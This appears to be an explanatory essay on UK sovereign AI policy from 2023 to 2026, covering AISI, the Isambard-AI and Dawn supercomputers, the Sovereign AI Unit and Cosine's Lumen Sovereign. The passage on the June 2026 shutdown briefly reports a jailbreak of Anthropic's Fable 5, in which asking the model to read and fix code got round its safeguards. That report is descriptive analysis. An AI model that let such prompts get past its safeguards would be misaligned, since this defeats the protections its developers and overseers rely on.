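In June 2026 American export controls interrupted British access to two leading models for three weeks. The debate then turned to what Britain could offer that others needed. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that month that sovereignty meant having enough leverage to make one's own choices and did not require owning every layer of the technology.

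The foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), advised against trying to out-build the United States or China. It wanted enough computing power in Britain for critical "inference" (running a trained model), with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and a set of technologies shared with other middle-sized powers. It considered separate national systems wasteful because dozens of countries had the same needs and fears.

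*The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an article by Coleman and Lawrence in the Centre for British Progress's newsletter, sets out a more detailed plan. It argues that American developers are short of sites, electricity and public tolerance for data centres, so Britain could offer them favourable terms in exchange for guaranteed access to their models. With money invested in Britain and contracts to honour, the companies would have a reason to lobby Washington if it restricted supply again. Britain has less to offer than it might. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a large data centre was worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid took ten months longer.

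Coleman and Lawrence also wanted enough computers under British legal and operational control to keep critical services running on open models if foreign models became unavailable. This brings back part of Great British Cloud for a different purpose. If 100,000 officials each used 100,000 word fragments a day on a model with 100 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each fragment, the service would take 300 days to use as much computing as training the model on a trillion fragments. Automated agents could use far more, but a basic fallback looks affordable for a country that could not afford to compete at the frontier.

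The bargaining half of the plan is less certain. A contract with an American company cannot stop the US government from issuing an order. Coleman and Lawrence regard expertise in AI safety as Britain's main source of leverage. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, was one of the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos before its release, but the June controls cut the institute off too. A domestic fallback would have been useful during those three weeks even if the US government had refused to negotiate.

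## What UK governments built and funded, 2023 to 2026

When Belfield's report appeared in May 2023, the government already had a team to give Britain its own capability in foundation models. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published by the government that April, described a Foundation Model Taskforce modelled on the one that had bought Covid vaccines. The new taskforce would answer directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and spend its £100m on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services. Ministers expected the first pilots within six months.

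The taskforce never built a national model. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said at the launch that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in making AI systems safe and reliable, and this soon became the taskforce's main work. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced its chair in June 2023, and Hogarth said he looked forward to a global summit on AI safety. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities.

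The change made practical sense because the £100m would go much further on testing than on training. Girolami and Wooldridge had warned that it would not pay for building a model from scratch. Companies may also be more willing to show unreleased models to a tester than to a competitor. But the change left nobody in government responsible for building a BritGPT.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The computers arrived more quickly. In July 2023 officials asked supercomputing centres whether any could host a large AI machine within a year. The University of Bristol had a car park on a science park with five megawatts of electricity (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). It proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs, the number the government's expert panel had recommended. The government asked instead for the largest machine the power supply would allow, which had 5,448 Nvidia chips.

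The first stage of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) consisted of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn, a Cambridge machine with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Bristol housed Isambard-AI in prefabricated modules. The module holding the first 168 chips reached an empty concrete pad in March 2024, and the chips were running about two weeks later. The full machine was due at the end of 2024 and opened in July 2025.

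McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of Isambard-AI at more than £200m for equipment and buildings, and more than £300m including electricity and staff for five or six years. Running continuously, it would supply 239 million to 286 million chip-hours in that time, at a little over £1 each. Even if the machine were idle half the time, a chip-hour would cost far less than the $5 to $7 that the Fortune article gave for renting an older chip. This supports public ownership of machines that researchers keep busy.

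The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage for the government in 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the consultants called the speed of the work "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. The project count is solid evidence of demand, but the other results depend on users' own accounts and economic modelling, which cannot show what the same researchers would have done without the machines.

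The machines are also ageing. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

### Cancellation and revival

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised to support the AI industry, remove planning barriers to data centres and create a National Data Library. It also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It did not include a public cloud or a national language model.

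In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour cancelled £1.3bn of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. The exascale machine in Edinburgh accounted for £800m and further expansion of the AIRR for £500m. Ministers said their predecessors had never set the money aside, which the Conservatives disputed. Isambard-AI and Dawn survived because their funding was already committed.

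The government soon reversed its policy. In January 2025 it accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, which called for the AIRR to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. In June it promised up to £750m for a new Edinburgh supercomputer, nearly the price of the one it had cancelled. In July the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out plans to spend up to £2bn by 2030, including the Edinburgh money and more than £1bn for the AIRR.

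The twentyfold target meant an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops", each a billion billion low-precision calculations a second. The government planned to buy dedicated supercomputers, rent cloud services, and look for private partners who might design, build and operate new machines. It put about £250m towards AI computing infrastructure in the first stage and promised competitions for cloud suppliers in 2025, but did not say how much of the £250m would go on cloud services. Some of the public money could therefore go to the large cloud companies.

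Under the roadmap, access would be open to everyone, but allocation would favour "big bets over small wins". There would be one route for general users, another for scientific priorities, and reserved time for AISI and the new Sovereign AI Unit. This is close to what Sastry and colleagues had recommended.

The UK government defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", and said in practice this meant computing capacity located in Britain and aligned with national goals. The government accepted foreign ownership of this capacity. It expected public machines to supply only a small share of the country's computing power, and private data centres the rest.

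### What Isambard-AI could train

A training run of 10²⁶ operations makes a good test of these machines, since American rules have used that figure to single out the largest models. One of Isambard-AI's chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic run might use 40% of that speed:

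5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 17 and a half months

The official speed of 21 exaflops is a theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the arithmetic most training requires. At that speed, the run would take only 55 days. If the AIRR reaches its 2030 target, the 17-and-a-half-month run would take less than four weeks.

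In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the largest models could still have used more than that, in a reply to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

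Isambard-AI could therefore have supplied enough computing power to train some of the leading models of 2026, if the government had dedicated it to one project for up to 18 months. That is much closer to the frontier than most critics of a national model expected in 2023. But a British team without Anthropic's methods would probably have got a weaker model from the same number of operations, and would have needed more computing power for experiments before the main run. This seems to strengthen Girolami and Wooldridge's case for building up an experienced team and weaken the case for simply buying more chips.

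### Public computing time for private companies

Labour chose to back several companies instead of building one national model. The £500m Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital fund. It can buy shares in British start-ups and give each up to a million GPU-hours on public machines, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Companies it invests in also get visa decisions within a working day. Its first investment, in April 2026, was in Callosum, which makes software for running AI systems. It also gave six other companies computing time.

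One of the six was Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding tools. Tarre (2026) reported in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours. The unit also obtained an option to join the company's next funding round. The option goes some way towards the return that Shearer and Davies wanted for the public, but the state would still have to pay for any shares.

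Cosine is using the time for the project that most resembles BritGPT. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) described Lumen Sovereign as a model that Cosine would train from scratch, entirely on Isambard-AI and with its own data. Customers would run it on their own computers, including ones with no outside connection, for work such as cybersecurity, money-laundering checks and legal review. Cosine aimed to finish it by the end of 2026.

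BT, banks and defence companies supported the project by signing memoranda of understanding to help shape the model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. BT's chief data and AI officer had asked MPs in 2023 for a national investment in language models. Vodafone also signed a memorandum, Mobile News reported in July in *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The memoranda are a sign of interest but weaker evidence of demand than orders would be.

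On the same assumptions as before, 500,000 GPU-hours amount to about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on slightly more than a trillion word fragments, but it is less than 1% of 10²⁶ operations. Even the unit's maximum award would reach only 1.4%. Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a "frontier" model, but on this budget it is unlikely to match the leading American systems on every kind of task. It could still be very useful to a bank or ministry that cannot send its data to an American company. At a little over £1 per GPU-hour, the award would cost the public about £600,000.

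A second project, UK-LLM, is closer to being a public model. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how it is training language models from scratch in Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Its researchers have used more than half a million GPU-hours to study how far such models generalise from their training text and how far they memorise it. Commercial developers have little reason to do this work, because few customers would pay for a Cornish-language model.

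The government also returned to something like the compute fund that Labour for the Long Term had proposed in March 2023. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported on 11 June 2026 that AI minister Kanishka Narayan had announced money to give open-source developers access to computing power.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, opened London Tech Week on 8 June by pledging £400m for sovereign computing. He said government should take risks and make its own bets while "making sure we are sovereign" (City AM, *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*). Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, described a £1.1bn hardware plan at the centre of a new computing strategy. Much of the spending was not new, because the strategy included the previously announced £750m Edinburgh supercomputer.

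The following day Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, though its other models kept running (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

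The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which in this case meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but Chow (2026) also reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that a way past the safeguards had prompted the order.

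The episode exposed a gap in the British government's definition of sovereignty. The order concerned who could use Fable 5, so it would have applied even if the model had been running in a British data centre. Good relations with the developer did not help either. AISI had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the 2025 roadmap had presented a partnership with Anthropic as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI.

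The University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI and so had an interest in the matter, called the shutdown "the perfect example of the risk" of relying on American technology. The risk is real, but this was a mild case, because American customers lost the models too and everyone could go back to the models they had been using a few days earlier. The shutdown is good evidence that critical services need a fallback, which Lumen Sovereign might in time provide, but much weaker evidence that Britain needs a model as good as Fable 5. A ban on chip exports would be harder to deal with, because Britain could not easily replace Isambard-AI, although the existing machine would keep running.

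### Policy under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer later in 2026, and the Sovereign AI programme continued. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged the government to write an AI sovereignty plan. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming merely a high-value customer for AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The advice implies that the government still had no such plan after three years of spending.

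The state was also becoming a customer of British AI companies. In August, HM Treasury invited start-ups to work on social problems (*£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). A separate £180m scheme, which pays companies to develop technology the government needs, awarded its first two contracts in December (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). Arondite received £3.1m for AI that can adapt to conditions on the front line, and Doubleword received £2m to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*, 2026). The companies keep the intellectual property, which makes the scheme attractive to them but leaves the public with less if they are later sold abroad.

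Start-ups and academics are now competing for the same machines. London Economics found that the AIRR had met demand during its first stage, but that the computing time promised to Sovereign AI companies was beginning to strain its capacity. In a separate forecast for the government, the consultancy Technopolis expected annual demand for AI computing to rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

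Technopolis also estimated that national facilities met about 15% of current demand, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 33 billion hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year, less than 0.2% of that total. Salmon noted that the survey behind the report probably overrepresented people who already used national machines. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the state should buy, though the strain on the AIRR is a good reason to buy some.

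### Resemblance and influence

By December 2026 most parts of the proposal had some equivalent, usually with a different owner or purpose:

| Proposal, 2023 | Nearest equivalent, December 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fund for researchers and civil society | Free time on the AIRR; support for open-source developers | Universities are the heaviest users, and civil society has no reserved share |
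| Great British Cloud | Isambard-AI and Dawn, with more machines and rented cloud services planned | Built mainly for research; private companies may run some of the new capacity |
| BritGPT | Lumen Sovereign and UK-LLM | One belongs to a company and the other specialises in minority languages |
| Computing power for audits and safety research | Reserved time for AISI | A government body does the testing, whereas the proposal also wanted unions and academics to do it |
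| AI industrial strategy | Sovereign AI Unit and the £180m development scheme | Money is spread across many private companies |

Some of these equivalents cannot have come from Belfield's report because they predate it. The expert panel recommended the AIRR on 6 March 2023, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues trace Isambard-AI to that recommendation. The taskforce that became AISI had been funded by April. The Sovereign AI Unit and the twentyfold target came later, so Belfield could have influenced them, but both appeared in the Action Plan, whose author, Clifford, had been advising Sunak's government on the taskforce since April 2023.

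Neither the taskforce announcement nor the 2025 roadmap mentions Belfield or BritGPT. His proposal may still have influenced them, since governments seldom credit briefings written for an opposition party, and Belfield had worked for Labour MPs and could have made his case in person. But Blair and Hague, the Alan Turing Institute and Onward were making similar proposals at the time, and ministers could have taken the idea of public computing power or a British model from any of them. The documents therefore show only that the government's plans resembled his.
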